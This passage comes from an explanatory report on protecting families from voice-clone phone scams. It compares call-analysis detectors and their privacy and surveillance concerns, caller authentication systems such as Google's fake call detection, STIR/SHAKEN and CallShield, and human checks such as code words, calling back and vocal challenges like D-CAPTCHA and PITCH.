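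As an alternative to requiring consent from everyone on a call, the FCC asked about limiting what the software may do, regardless of who has consented. It could ban tools from recording calls, keeping transcripts or other data about them, disclosing what people said, or using the analysis for anything except a warning. These limits would protect honest callers without letting a fraudster block the analysis by refusing consent. But a strict ban on keeping data would also stop a detector from logging its own warnings, which the person who received the call might later want to show to the police.

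NCLC wanted the FCC to prohibit call analysis in the network altogether. One of its examples was the 988 suicide and crisis line, whose staff make follow-up calls to people who have contacted it. A detector that checks calls from unfamiliar numbers might well analyse such a call. NCLC accepted programs that users install and can turn off, but not ones that come with the phone or arrive in an update. That condition would rule out most detectors for ordinary calls, because Android and iOS don't give installed apps access to the caller's audio. The programs that NCLC cited as acceptable work from voicemail, call screening or information about the number, and wouldn't detect a cloned voice in a live conversation.

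The Future of Privacy Forum (2024), a non-profit, told the inquiry that analysing private calls involves privacy risks "with or without consent". It advised the FCC to evaluate the tools before requiring anyone to use them. It also suggested confidential computing, which isolates data inside a processor so that other software can't read it. This could make network detectors safer, though customers would still have to trust the company to set it up properly.

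The inquiry does not appear to have led to rules on call analysis. The robocall proposal that the FCC (2026) adopted in July concerns a database of phone companies and their measures against illegal calls.

### Could the same software listen for something else?

When Google announced its scam detector in May 2024, several privacy experts objected that it could become a surveillance tool. Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the encrypted messaging app Signal, called the detector "incredibly dangerous", according to mousehub's *Dangerous?*, a forum copy of a news report. She argued that Google could program the same technology to look for other subjects, such as requests for abortion services. A few months later, National Law Review's *FCC's New Notice of Inquiry* (2024) raised a similar worry about the FCC's inquiry and asked whether this was "Big Brother's Origin Story".

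nadim.computer's *Critique of the TechCrunch Article on Google's Call-Scanning AI* (2024) summarises three more objections and argues against them. The cryptographer Matthew Green imagined a future in which phones must prove that they have scanned a person's data before a service will accept it. Lukasz Olejnik welcomed the protection against scams but feared that someone would repurpose it for social surveillance. Michael Veale worried about legislators, since the EU was already considering laws that would require scanning on people's devices.

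The blog responds that the danger comes from reporting what a scan finds rather than from the scan itself. Apple's abandoned 2021 plan to look for child abuse images would have reported matches to the company, whereas Google's detector only warns the phone's owner. Spam filters and photo apps have analysed private material locally for years. Google also says that the processing stays on the device and that users have to turn it on. Its 2026 post *Staying One Step Ahead*, which announces the detector for Samsung's Galaxy S26, adds that the detector is never used in calls with contacts.

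This answers the objection that the detector is already a surveillance tool, but not the concern that it could become one. Once a phone can analyse calls and receives regular updates, a company or government would only have to change what the detector looks for and add a way to report matches. The blog describes this concern as speculative, and there is no sign that Google has used the detector for anything else. However, SK Telecom's family alerts already send a detector's result to another person. Their purpose is benign, but they show how easily a maker can add reporting to a local warning.

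The risk also depends on the type of detector. A small change to the instructions of a conversation detector built on a language model could probably make it detect another subject. A voice detector can't identify a question about abortion, but its maker could more easily adapt it to recognise particular speakers, which would worry a journalist's sources more than it would worry the mother.

### Checking a maker's promises

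A buyer can turn off the phone's data connection and make an ordinary call with a synthetic voice. If the warning still appears, the scoring happens on the phone. The app may still upload something later, so the buyer should also watch its network traffic for several days, including when the phone is on Wi-Fi. Encryption usually hides the content, but the amount of data gives some indication of what was sent. The table shows rough sizes for one side of a ten-minute narrowband call, assuming 1,500 words of English.

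| What the app might send | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Uncompressed audio | 9.6 MB |
| Audio compressed for a mobile call | 0.9 MB |
| Transcript | 9 KB |
| A one-byte score every half second | 1.2 KB |
| Number, time and verdict | under 0.1 KB |

Uploaded audio is fairly easy to notice in an app's network traffic, but a transcript is not, because it may be no larger than the several kilobytes that setting up an encrypted connection can take. A tester can look for text by comparing calls of equal length in which people say very different amounts. If the uploads grow with the number of words, the app may be sending a transcript. With an app like ixi-O, which may carry the call over the internet, the tester has to separate the call traffic first. A regulator can also require the maker to show what the encrypted data contains.

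Default settings vary between features, so each one needs checking. Google leaves Scam Detection off for phone calls but turns its equivalent for text messages on, because it considers calls more fleeting than stored messages. Leaving a detector off by default respects people's choice, but it doesn't protect anyone who never finds the setting. Asking users during the phone's set-up whether to turn it on would be a reasonable compromise, provided that this question is separate from any about summaries or sharing data.

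The buyer should ask how long the maker and its contractors keep audio, transcripts, summaries, verdicts and phone numbers, and compare the answers with the privacy policy. In LG Uplus's case, that comparison would have revealed the transcripts sent to other companies. The maker should also say where its training calls came from. LG Uplus used 2 million calls, each of which presumably involved a second person.

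A tester can easily check whether the other party is notified by calling the phone and listening. Scam Detection beeps at the start of a call and every few minutes afterwards. The beep counts as notice only if callers know what it means, so the tester should ask some of them. A short spoken message would be clearer. It would also tell a fraudster that the detector is on, but the phone's owner is no worse off if he hangs up.

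Park and colleagues recommend that governments certify such apps and audit them regularly. An audit should cover the maker's servers and contractors as well as the phone, since a test of the voice detector alone would not have found the cache error at LG Uplus. Auditors should also repeat it after major updates, because updates can change what the app collects as well as improve the detector.

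## Authenticating the caller's device or number

Checking where a call comes from avoids most of these privacy problems, because no software has to analyse the caller's words or voice. The available systems differ mainly in whether confirmation comes from the caller's phone, a bank's app or a phone company.

### Google's fake call detection

Lynch, Kensinger and Schetrit (2026), in *How Android helps keep you safe from impersonation scams*, announced Google's fake call detection on 2 June 2026. If the mother has saved her son's number and both phones support the feature, it works as follows:

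1. When the son calls, his phone also sends hers an encrypted confirmation. It travels over RCS (Rich Communication Services), the messaging standard behind Google Messages.
2. If the confirmation arrives, the call continues as usual.
3. If it doesn't arrive, her phone sends a query to his.
4. If his phone replies that it isn't making a call, hers displays a warning that advises her to hang up.

A fraudster who spoofs the son's number still can't make the son's phone confirm the call. A weak data connection can also prevent a confirmation from arriving, so the query in step 3 helps avoid false warnings.

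Both people need Android 12 or later and must use Phone by Google for calls. They also need Google's Contacts and Messages apps, with RCS working in Messages. The feature is on by default, and Google began the rollout with its Pixel phones. Google says Phone by Google is already the default calling app on most Android devices. People with iPhones can't use the feature.

Google doesn't say in its announcement what happens when the son's phone is off or has no data connection. According to Google, the warning depends on a reply from his phone, so the mother would presumably get no warning if his phone couldn't reply. SecurityBrief UK instead reports that a missing confirmation is enough to trigger the warning. In that case, a son calling from a place with voice coverage but no data could cause a false alarm. Google's version is more likely to be right because Google built the feature. A tester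 could check which account is right by switching off one phone and calling the other through a service that displays the first phone's number.

Google also doesn't say whether the son's phone checks who he is calling. If the phone reports only that a call is in progress, a spoofed call to his mother might get through while he is phoning someone else.

If the mother sees no warning, her son's phone may therefore have confirmed the call or been unable to respond, or one of the phones may not support the feature. Google doesn't describe any way for her to tell which. A visible "confirmed" mark would help if she understood that calls without one are often genuine.

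Samsung may add a similar check that also uses RCS. Mehta (2026) reports on a leaked version of the software in *Samsung's Phone app could start checking if calls from contacts are being spoofed*. The check needs an internet connection and covers only saved contacts. Google says it chose RCS, an open standard, so that other companies could adopt the method. It isn't clear whether a Samsung phone could confirm a call to a phone that uses Google's app.

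### Verified financial calls

For calls from banks, Google offers a separate check called verified financial calls. When a call appears to come from a participating bank, the phone queries the bank's app, according to Google's *Protect yourself from likely scam calls*. If the bank confirms the call, it continues, but if the bank can't confirm it, the phone hangs up and later shows a notification. The bank can also list numbers it uses only to receive calls, and the phone ends any call that displays one of them.

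Only the customer's phone and the bank have to take part. The phone needs Android 11 or later and the bank's app, and the customer must have already signed in to the app. The first participants were Revolut, Itaú and Nubank, according to Reverseau's *Android 17 Adds Auto-Hangup for Bank Impersonation Scam Calls*.

Hanging up is a much stronger response than a warning, and in the earlier example with invented figures, it was worthwhile only if the chance of a scam was above 9.1%. A call that displays a number the bank never calls from is almost certainly fake, so it easily meets that threshold. A call that the bank fails to confirm is less clear-cut. Help Net Security's *Android pushes new scam, theft, and AI protections in 2026 update wave* (2026) reports that the phone hangs up if the app finds no active call, which is good evidence of fraud. But Google's help page says that the phone hangs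 up if the bank "can't confirm" the call, which might include cases where the phone couldn't connect to the bank.

Help Net Security also cites a Europol estimate that calls with spoofed bank numbers cause losses of $980 million a year worldwide. That is about as much as the FTC attributes to fake businesses in the United States alone. The estimate may be too low, but many fake bank employees do call from numbers that don't belong to any bank. Verified financial calls can't stop these calls, because the phone doesn't query the bank's app when the number isn't the bank's.

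### How phone companies sign numbers

STIR/SHAKEN is a set of standards that lets phone companies vouch for the number a call displays. The company that puts the call onto an internet-based phone network creates a record containing the number, the company's name and its level of confidence in the number. It signs the record with a secret key and sends it with the call. The recipient's phone company then checks the signature with the matching public key.

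The level of confidence, called an attestation, depends on what the signing company knows. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal to tighten the American rules, sets out the three levels. The last two columns of the table come from *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) by TransNexus, which uses data from hundreds of phone companies that buy TransNexus' software.

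| Level | Does the company know its customer? | Has it confirmed the customer's right to the number? | Share of all calls | Robocalls at this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | 33.8% | 1.6% |
| B | Yes | No | 5.7% | 3.8% |
| C | Not necessarily | No | 8.0% | 7.8% |

An A-level call is much less likely to be a robocall than a C-level call. But A-level calls are so common that they still account for about 39% of the robocalls in the table. These figures are weak evidence about cloned voices, because robocalls aren't always scams and a fraudster who phones the mother personally isn't making a robocall.

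A valid A-level signature shows that a phone company has vouched for the caller's right to use the number. It doesn't show who is speaking or whether the caller is honest. Google tells customers of its Fi phone service that calls from verified numbers may still be spam and that unverified calls may still be valid.

The phone company may also be wrong about a caller's right to use a number. Lingo Telecom gave A-level signatures to 3,978 of the spoofed robocalls that imitated President Biden. According to the FCC, Lingo had simply accepted its customer's assurance that it had the right to use the numbers. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 banks, retailers and healthcare providers. More than half had an A-level or B-level signature.

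The FCC blames unclear rules as well as dishonest companies. A business may get its numbers from one company and place its calls through another, which has no record of who owns the numbers. A reseller can also stand between the caller and the company that signs the call. The FCC has proposed requiring the company that deals directly with the caller to choose the attestation level.

### Older networks and the rules in 2026

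Signatures travel only over internet-based networks. A call that crosses an older network loses its signature, even if both the son's and the mother's phone companies follow the standard. TransNexus found that the share of calls arriving with a signature fell from 49% in October 2024 to 38% in September 2025, which it partly attributed to calls crossing older networks. By August 2026 the share had risen to 54.8%, the highest TransNexus has recorded. (The three levels in the table add up to only 47.5%, and TransNexus doesn't explain the difference.)

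Coverage also depends on the size of the phone company. TNS (2026), a company that analyses robocalls, reports that 85% of traffic between the largest American carriers was signed in 2025, compared with 17.5% between smaller ones. A mother who uses a small rural carrier may therefore get signatures on few of her calls.

American phone companies must use STIR/SHAKEN on their internet-based networks unless they are exempt. They must also describe their measures against illegal calls in a public database, which had over 11,000 entries in July 2026, according to the FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026). Other companies may not accept calls directly from a company that isn't in the database.

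In May 2026, the FCC proposed three measures to preserve more signatures. Companies could no longer deliberately send calls over older networks when a route that preserves signatures is available, a tactic that industry groups say scammers use. Most companies would have to block unsigned calls that reach them directly over the internet, except emergency and other public safety calls. Companies in the middle of a route would have to sign calls that arrive from older networks. But a company in the middle can give only a C-level signature, the lowest level, because it doesn't know the caller, so the son's genuine call could still arrive with a C.

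An earlier proposal would give older networks two years to switch to internet technology or adopt another way to authenticate calls, according to Cloud Communications' *Non-IP Networks and STIR/SHAKEN*. It was still pending in May. On 19 November 2026 the FCC voted to bar several Chinese telecom companies from direct access to American phone numbers, as Phillips (2026) reports in *Fed up with robocalls?*. Barring them may make it harder for some scammers to get numbers, but it doesn't restore signatures lost on older networks.

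Too few calls currently carry an A-level signature for its absence to be a useful warning. A phone that warned about every call without one would flag about two-thirds of all calls. The signatures are more useful to phone companies, which can combine them with other evidence when deciding which calls to block.

### CallShield's mark in the caller's speech

CallShield, a research prototype, sends authentication data through the call's audio, so it needs neither an internet connection nor cooperation from phone companies. A neural network hides the data in the speaker's voice as a faint watermark, placing one bit in each 40-millisecond frame of narrowband speech, or 25 bits per second (Rabhi, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026, *CALLSHIELD*). The short frames keep the added delay below 200 milliseconds, above which people notice echoes and start talking over each other.

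The son and the mother must both have the software, and their phones must already share a secret key. Each pair of people needs its own key, so a family of five would need ten. A call then involves four hidden messages:

1. The son's phone sends a start signal.
2. The mother's phone replies with a challenge of 128 bits, half of them a random number for this call only.
3. The son's phone combines the challenge with the shared key to calculate a response, and sends it back.
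4. The mother's phone does the same calculation. If the results match, it sends a signal that the check has succeeded.

A recording of an earlier call doesn't help a fraudster, because the next challenge will be different. A fraudster without the key would have to guess a 128-bit response, which is practically impossible. Rabhi and colleagues report that CallShield accepted no callers without the key.

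The check is slow because the channel carries little data. An error-correcting code expands the challenge and the response to 511 bits each, and each takes about 20 seconds to send. A check that succeeded on the first attempt took 54.8 seconds. Checks that needed three attempts averaged 62.5 seconds, close to the team's reported overall average of 63 seconds, and the slowest took 106 seconds. A minute is soon enough to stop a bank transfer, but the mother may already be very frightened by then.

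Rabhi and colleagues tested CallShield on recordings of American telephone conversations. At the normal watermark strength, the software read 92% of bits correctly on clean audio, but only 67% of 16-bit messages arrived without an error. With error correction, 86% of complete checks succeeded on the first attempt. Allowing up to three attempts, with a stronger watermark each time, raised success to 99.2% on clean audio and at least 95% with moderate noise, echo or filtering.

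These results may not carry over to real calls. The team simulated the phone line, and its list of distortions doesn't include a speech codec, although codecs did more damage than lost bandwidth in the study by Klein and colleagues. The team also assumed that bits fail independently, whereas a lost packet can destroy several in a row. Many failures occurred in silence or in long, low vowels, which hide a watermark poorly. The mother's own speech has to carry the challenge, so the check could take longer if she mostly listens.

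CallShield would also be difficult to install because it has to change the outgoing voice as well as read the incoming one. Ordinary apps can't capture the other person's voice on a cellular call, so a phone maker would probably have to build it in.

### How many calls are covered

A voice detector can check every call to the phone it runs on. Fake call detection and CallShield work only if both phones take part. If a share p of phones take part and people call each other at random, the chance that both do is

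coverage = p × p

If half of all phones take part, a quarter of calls are covered.

| Phones taking part | Calls a voice detector can check | Calls with both phones taking part |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 6% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 71% | 71% | 50% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% |

If the real contact's phone is reachable for a query only 90% of the time, fake call detection could expose a spoofed call in 22.5% of pairs rather than 25%.

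But people don't call each other at random. Relatives may buy the same brand of phone or help each other choose settings. If half of all phones take part and 70% of the calls from those phones go to other participating phones, coverage is 35%. Coverage can't exceed 50% in this example, because half of all calls come from phones without the feature.

A family can cover every call between its members by using compatible phones, even if few other people do. Google's feature can't provide this for a family that mixes iPhones and Android phones.

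### Calls that pass the checks

The table shows how the three checks on personal calls handle six calls to the mother if she and her son use both fake call detection and CallShield.

| Call | Fake call detection | STIR/SHAKEN | CallShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone with the son's spoofed number, his phone on | Warning | Should not get an A-level signature, but may | Not authenticated |
| Clone with the son's spoofed number, his phone off | Probably no warning | Should not get an A-level signature, but may | Not authenticated |
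| Clone from an unfamiliar number | No check | A-level signature possible | Not authenticated |
| Clone on the son's stolen, unlocked phone | Passes | A-level signature possible | Passes |
| Clone from a phone that has taken over the son's number | Unclear | A-level signature possible | Not authenticated |
| The real son on a borrowed phone | No check | A-level signature possible | Not authenticated |

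Authentication gives the same result for a cloned voice calling from an unfamiliar number as for the real son calling from a borrowed phone. The fraudster doesn't need to spoof the son's number, because he can explain the unfamiliar one by saying "I've lost my phone, this is a friend's." Gangs can also get real numbers in bulk with SIM boxes, machines that hold many SIM cards. If CallShield warned about every call it couldn't authenticate, it would flag nearly every stranger, as well as the son calling from a borrowed phone in a real emergency.

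A stolen phone passes every check if the thief can unlock it, because the call comes from the son's phone, which contains the key. A phone controlled by malware passes for the same reason. A thief can also persuade a phone company to move the son's number to a new SIM card. STIR/SHAKEN can't detect this, because the phone company now links the number to the thief's card. CallShield can, because the key stays on the son's old phone. The result for Google's feature depends on whether the thief can register the number for RCS on another phone and whether the mother's phone detects the change. Google's announcement doesn't cover this case.

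Fraudsters can also avoid the phone network by calling through a messaging app from an account they have taken over. Fake call detection checks calls in Phone by Google, and STIR/SHAKEN signs phone numbers, so neither would check such a call.

### False warnings and privacy costs

Authentication checks avoid the errors that accents, illness and noise suppression cause in voice detectors. Someone who speaks through a speech device passes as easily as anyone else, provided they call from their own phone.

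Google hasn't published a false alarm rate for fake call detection. False warnings could occur when a genuine call displays the son's number but comes from another device, such as an office phone system set up to show his mobile number. Such errors would probably be rare overall but would affect the same families repeatedly. In the earlier calculation, a voice detector could raise only one false alarm in about 17,700 genuine calls for half of its warnings to be correct. Fake call detection has a better chance of meeting that standard because it warns only after the contact's phone has indicated that it didn't make the call, but that would need testing.

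If the mother's phone warned her whenever CallShield's check failed on a call from her son, it would flag 0.8% of his genuine calls on a clean line and up to 5% on a poor one. By comparison, Microsoft's best voice detector was tested at a false alarm rate of 1%. CallShield would therefore be better used to confirm genuine calls than to warn about the rest.

Fake call detection involves little personal data. The phones exchange encrypted messages that Google can't read, according to SecurityBrief UK. The feature doesn't analyse anyone's speech, so it largely avoids the question of whether the caller has consented. However, encryption doesn't necessarily hide that two phones exchanged messages at a particular time. Ordinary caller ID, which shares a settings page with fake call detection, sends Google the numbers of callers who aren't in the user's contacts, according to Google's *Use caller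 ID & spam protection*.

Signed numbers raise a different privacy problem, because a phone company can vouch for its customers only if it knows who they are. The FCC has proposed that phone companies collect each new or renewing customer's name, address, government ID number and a second phone number. According to Bode (2026), sixteen groups have objected that this would seriously undermine privacy. The plan would make it harder to get an anonymous phone, which a journalist's source or someone hiding from a violent partner may need. A voice detector on the mother's phone doesn't require her callers to provide any of this information.

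## Asking the caller for proof

A mother can often tell a cloned voice from her real son calling on a borrowed phone, even when a device check can't. She can ask for a code word, hang up and call her son's usual number, or ask the caller to do something with his voice that a generator would handle badly.

### Choosing and using a code word

A family code word is one kind of shared secret. The FBI (2025) told families in December to create one, repeating advice from its May alert. Starling, a British bank, launched a campaign for "safe phrases" in September 2024, according to CNN (2024). These phrases are for friends and relatives. Starling says it will never ask for one, so a caller who claims to be from Starling and asks for one is a fraudster.

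Starling Bank's *Safe Phrases* recommends a phrase that is short, random and different from any password. The National Cybersecurity Alliance, an American non-profit, warns against common words, birthdays and pets' names. The phrase can be much simpler than a password, because a computer can try millions of passwords but the mother can hang up after one wrong answer. If she picks a word at random from 2,000 common ones, a caller has a 1 in 2,000 chance of guessing it on the first try. If she uses a pet's name and the family has posted about three pets, the chance is 1 in 3.

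Relatives should share the code word in person. Starling advises people never to save it digitally and, if they have to write it down, to use paper and keep it somewhere safe. A thief who unlocked the son's phone could read the word if it were saved in a note there. People who also use a code word at work should choose a different one for their family, so that a leak in one group doesn't affect the other.

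During a call, only the person asking for help should say the code word. Otherwise, a fraudster could phone the son in his mother's cloned voice, ask him to prove who he is, and use his answer on her. The mother also shouldn't give hints. *Question EVERYTHING*, advice from the Police and Crime Commissioner who oversees the police in Surrey, England, says never to prompt a caller with personal information. A caller who sobs "I can't think, was it the dog?" may be trying to get her to correct him.

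Starling suggests changing the phrase occasionally, and immediately if it may no longer be private. Frequent changes raise the chance that someone remembers only the old phrase, so rehearsing the same one may work better than replacing it on a schedule. But the family should replace it after any real use, because people near the caller could have heard it.

### How many people have one

*Face Value* (2026), an online survey by the security company Malwarebytes of 1,500 adults in the United States, Britain, Germany, Austria and Switzerland, reports that 18% had created a family code word. The company's press release about the survey (Malwarebytes, 2026) gives 13%. Neither document explains the difference, but by either figure more than four in five respondents had no code word, while 81% worried about someone stealing their family's likeness.

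Some groups may be better prepared. *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults* (LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues, 2025) reports on focus groups with 37 residents of an American retirement community, aged 70 to 94. Many said they had already agreed on code words with relatives, though the study gives no count. In *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), an interview study of blind and partially sighted people, one participant's family adopted code words after older people she knew received fake emergency calls. A spoken word may suit these users better than an on-screen pop-up.

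There appears to be no evidence on how many people can remember their code word under stress. Researchers could find out by staging emergency calls several months after families choose a word. They would need to test both whether the person who answers remembers to ask for the word and whether the caller remembers it.

### How code words fail

A family's code word may already be public, for example if it's the name of a holiday village that appears in the son's photos. The answers to personal questions may be public too, so Surrey advises asking for exact details of a shared memory, which are harder to find online than a school or a street. A question can also expose an impostor. When a caller claimed to be her grandson, a participant in LaRubbio and colleagues' study said she had three grandsons and asked which one he was, and he hung up.

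A fraudster may also have learned the word in an earlier call, and because the word stays the same, he can use it again or sell it. CallShield, the automatic check by Rabhi and colleagues, avoids this problem because its answer is different on every call. People can't calculate a new answer in their heads, so a family has to replace its word as soon as anyone tells it to a suspicious caller. LBC's *AI voice cloning scam warning issued by bank* also warns that safe words can leak, and suggests checking the request with a trusted friend or relative.

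Genuine relatives will sometimes forget the word. If one in ten does, and 99 of every 100 urgent requests in the son's voice are genuine, then about ten genuine calls and one fake would fail the test. If only half the requests were genuine, about one failure in eleven would come from a genuine caller. A wrong answer is therefore a good reason to delay payment and call back, but not to refuse help altogether.

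The most common failure may be that nobody asks for proof. LaRubbio and colleagues point out that people have to suspect a call before they use a code word, and better clones give them less reason to. Suspicion isn't always enough, since 8% of the more than 3,000 adults in Starling's survey said they would send as much as a friend or relative requested even if the call seemed strange. A family can avoid relying on suspicion by making it a rule to ask for the word whenever a caller wants money urgently, however convincing the caller sounds. A phone that detects such a request could remind the person who answered to ask.

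### Calling back on a known number

If the mother hangs up and calls her son's usual number, the network connects her to his phone, even if the first caller spoofed that number. A perfect voice clone doesn't help the fraudster then, because he is no longer on the line.

She should use the number saved in her contacts or written on paper, not one the caller gives her. Pressing "call back" in the call log is also risky, because it reconnects her to the fraudster if he used an unfamiliar number. When a call seems to come from a bank, many British customers can dial 159 to reach their own bank, as LBC explains.

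Calling back also works when someone else speaks for the son. A nurse or lawyer can't be expected to know the family's code word, but the mother can look up the hospital or law firm and phone its main number.

The main weakness is that the son may not answer. Some participants in LaRubbio and colleagues' study expected the method to fail if they couldn't reach their relatives at once. One planned to ask the caller who else in the family knew about the emergency and then phone that person. If the son doesn't answer, the mother learns little, since he could be in trouble or just in a meeting. If a thief has stolen his phone or moved his number to another SIM card, the thief may answer. The mother can then ask for the code word or phone another relative.

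### Apps that redirect outgoing calls

Malicious software on the mother's phone can stop her from reaching the number she dials. *HearMeOut* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2022), a study from the Korean university KAIST, examined 1,017 Android apps that victims of phone scams had reported between 2018 and 2021. Of these, 978 could redirect outgoing calls to the scammers.

The scam usually begins with a text message that offers a cheaper loan or parcel tracking and links to the app. Most of the apps (824) posed as banking apps. When the victim dialled a real bank's number, the app replaced it with the criminals' number before the phone made the call. More than half the apps covered the call screen with a fake one showing the number the victim had dialled, and 521 could play a recorded greeting like the bank's own.

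On average, each app had a list of 791 numbers to redirect. They belonged to banks, lenders, government agencies and the directory enquiry service that a suspicious victim might call to check a number. A call to a relative would probably have gone through, but criminals targeting a particular family could add a relative's number to the list.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on 45 Android users who had recently called a large Korean bank. Each participant received a phone with a fake banking app already installed and called the bank's service centre to ask about loans. An actor with three years' experience in a bank call centre answered and asked for personal details.

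Of the 23 participants without protection, 20 (87%) believed they had reached the bank, and 16 gave the actor personal information. All 20 said they trusted the person because they had dialled the number themselves. Half had received scam calls before, so experience with ordinary phone fraud did little to protect them. With so few participants, the true share of people deceived could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 97%. The participants hadn't installed the app themselves, so the study measures how well redirection works on an infected phone, not how many phones become infected.

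The other 22 participants had HearMeOut, the team's proposed defence, which modifies Android itself. It compares the number the user dialled with the number the phone is about to call. Legitimate apps may add digits, such as a prefix, but they keep the original number. If the original number is missing from the new one, HearMeOut stops the call and displays a warning.

None of the 22 people called the criminals' number. Eight hadn't read the warning carefully, but they were safe because the call button connected them to the number they had dialled. The team deliberately provided no button for calling the redirected number. This design is a good model for other warnings because it doesn't rely on a frightened person reading a message.

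In tests with 12 working criminal apps and 33 legitimate ones, HearMeOut made no errors and added an average delay of 0.36 milliseconds. But Google or a phone maker would have to build it into Android, because ordinary apps can't monitor other apps closely enough. Google restricted call redirection in Android 10, but criminals could avoid the restriction by building their apps for an older version. Later updates may have made this harder. According to Kim and colleagues, iPhones don't let apps redirect calls.

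A mother who has recently installed an app from a link should call back from another phone. A landline or a neighbour's mobile is enough, since a malicious app affects only the phone it is on.

### Why unusual vocal tasks were hard to fake

A caller can also try to prove that he isn't using a voice generator. In *DF-Captcha*, Mirsky (2022) proposed giving suspicious callers a task that is easy for a person but hard for a generator, such as humming a tune, whistling or repeating a phrase in a given rhythm. The name comes from CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots.

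Developers trained the live voice converters of the time mostly on ordinary speech, so the converters handled other sounds badly. Whispering barely uses the vocal cords, so it lacks the pitch that some converters track. If music is playing, the converter has to change the voice without changing the music. A fraudster could train a converter on a wider range of sounds, but he was unlikely to have recordings of the son singing or whispering, and a larger model might have been too slow for a live call.

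Yasur, Frankovits and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake CAPTCHA*, turned the idea into an automatic system called D-CAPTCHA:

1. The caller says his name, and the system records it.
2. A recorded message gives him a random task, such as knocking three times while introducing himself.
3. After a tone, he has about one second to begin.
4. Software checks whether the response sounds real, contains the task and is in the same voice as the name.
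5. If the response passes, the person receiving the call hears the recorded name and decides whether to accept.

The time limit makes it harder to prepare a better fake with slower software. Comparing the two voices should catch a fraudster who turns off the converter for the task, but the comparison worked less well for humming and coughing, which reveal little about who is making the sound.

For the test, 20 English-speaking volunteers recorded responses to nine kinds of task, and a 2021 converter called StarGANv2-VC produced the fakes. D-CAPTCHA judged 91% to 100% of responses correctly, depending on the task. It caught at least 89% of the fakes and rejected at most 2.3% of the genuine responses. On ordinary speech, the best detector in the comparison was 71% accurate and caught 66% of fakes at a false alarm rate of 1%. However, the test used only one converter, and *D-CAPTCHA++* (2024)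 later found that an attacker could fool the automatic checks.

### PITCH and the next converter

In *PITCH* (2024), Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues tested 20 tasks on a larger scale. They collected 18,600 recordings from 100 people and used a newer converter, FreeVC, to make 1.6 million fakes. Six of D-CAPTCHA's nine tasks no longer worked well against FreeVC.

PITCH gives each response a score for how badly it has gone wrong:

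score = ⅓ × [(1 − C) + W + (1 − Q/5)]

C is 1 if the caller performed the task and 0 if he didn't, W is the share of the sentence's word information that was lost, and Q is a sound-quality rating out of 5. A clear response with C = 1, W = 0.1 and Q = 4 scores 0.10, while a garbled one with C = 0, W = 0.4 and Q = 3.5 scores 0.57. In the tests with human listeners, the software classified any response scoring above 0.25 as fake.

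The table shows results for some of the tasks. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing, and 100% is perfect separation of real and fake voices. The human listeners judged a smaller set with especially convincing fakes.

| Task | AUC of the software | Accuracy of human listeners |
|---|---|---|
| None, ordinary speech | 56% | 52.2% |
| Speak over instrumental music | 98% | 89.2% |
| Cup a hand over the mouth | 97% | 84.9% |
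| Say foreign words | 97% | 58.5% |
| Whisper | 92% | 69.6% |
| Speak in a high pitch | 86% | 84.5% |

The software's average AUC across the ten best tasks was 88.7%, but the team chose those tasks using the same recordings, so the average is somewhat too high. Comparing it with the 56% result for ordinary speech may also overstate how much the tasks help, because the score wasn't designed to find traces of a generator. Two existing voice detectors that the team tried had AUCs of 75.1% and 86.0%.

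On the harder set, people were right 72.6% of the time and the software 87.7%. When people could see the software's answer and change their own, their accuracy rose to 79.4%. They corrected 45% of their mistakes when the software was right, but switched to the wrong answer in 30% of the cases where they had been right and the software was wrong. Using the software's answer whenever it was more confident than the person raised accuracy to 84.5%, still below the software on its own.

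Nobody appears to have repeated either test with generators from 2025 or 2026, and Mittal and colleagues didn't test commercial generators such as ElevenLabs. *Expose Your Disguise* (2026) reports that live voice conversion can now take less than 0.1 seconds, so D-CAPTCHA's one-second limit is already weak. The published accuracy figures are therefore out of date and shouldn't be used to choose a defence today.

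Mittal and colleagues argue that generators will always fail some task, because they don't simulate the physics of human speech. That may be too optimistic, since a generator trained on enough whispering can learn to whisper without simulating a throat. Defenders can keep adding tasks, but they would have to test each one on new generators, much as the makers of voice detectors test their detectors.

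Genuine callers can fail these tests too. When the team asked people to speak while holding their nose, only 43% of the recordings passed a check by human listeners. A phone's noise suppression might remove music that a caller plays when asked, and someone who uses a speech device can't whisper.

### Comparing the three checks

The times for code words and calling back are estimates. Mittal and colleagues report that a spoken task takes about six seconds, not counting the instructions.

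| | Code word | Calling back | Spoken challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | A few seconds | A minute or two if the relative answers | About 6 seconds per task |
| Preparation | Both people agree on a word and remember it | A number in the contacts or on paper | A list of tasks tested on current generators, preferably with software to judge the response |
| Burden on the victim | Asking for the word and not giving hints | Hanging up on someone who is pleading for help | Giving a strange instruction and judging the result |
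| Effect of better generators | None on the secret, though a convincing voice makes people less likely to ask | None once the victim hangs up | May make the task useless |

Hanging up is probably the hardest of these for a parent, since persuasive callers can get even people who suspect a machine to comply. A family can make it easier by agreeing in advance that nobody will take offence. The son can then expect his mother to say "I'm going to call you straight back", and if a caller begs her not to, she has another reason to do it.

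Spoken challenges suit organisations better than families. Mittal and colleagues say that families can often protect themselves by calling back or asking personal questions, and they designed PITCH mainly for call centres, which receive calls from many strangers and can train staff to give the challenges. Even there, a distorted response is useful evidence against a caller, but a clean one doesn't prove that the voice is real, because the caller may be using a newer generator.
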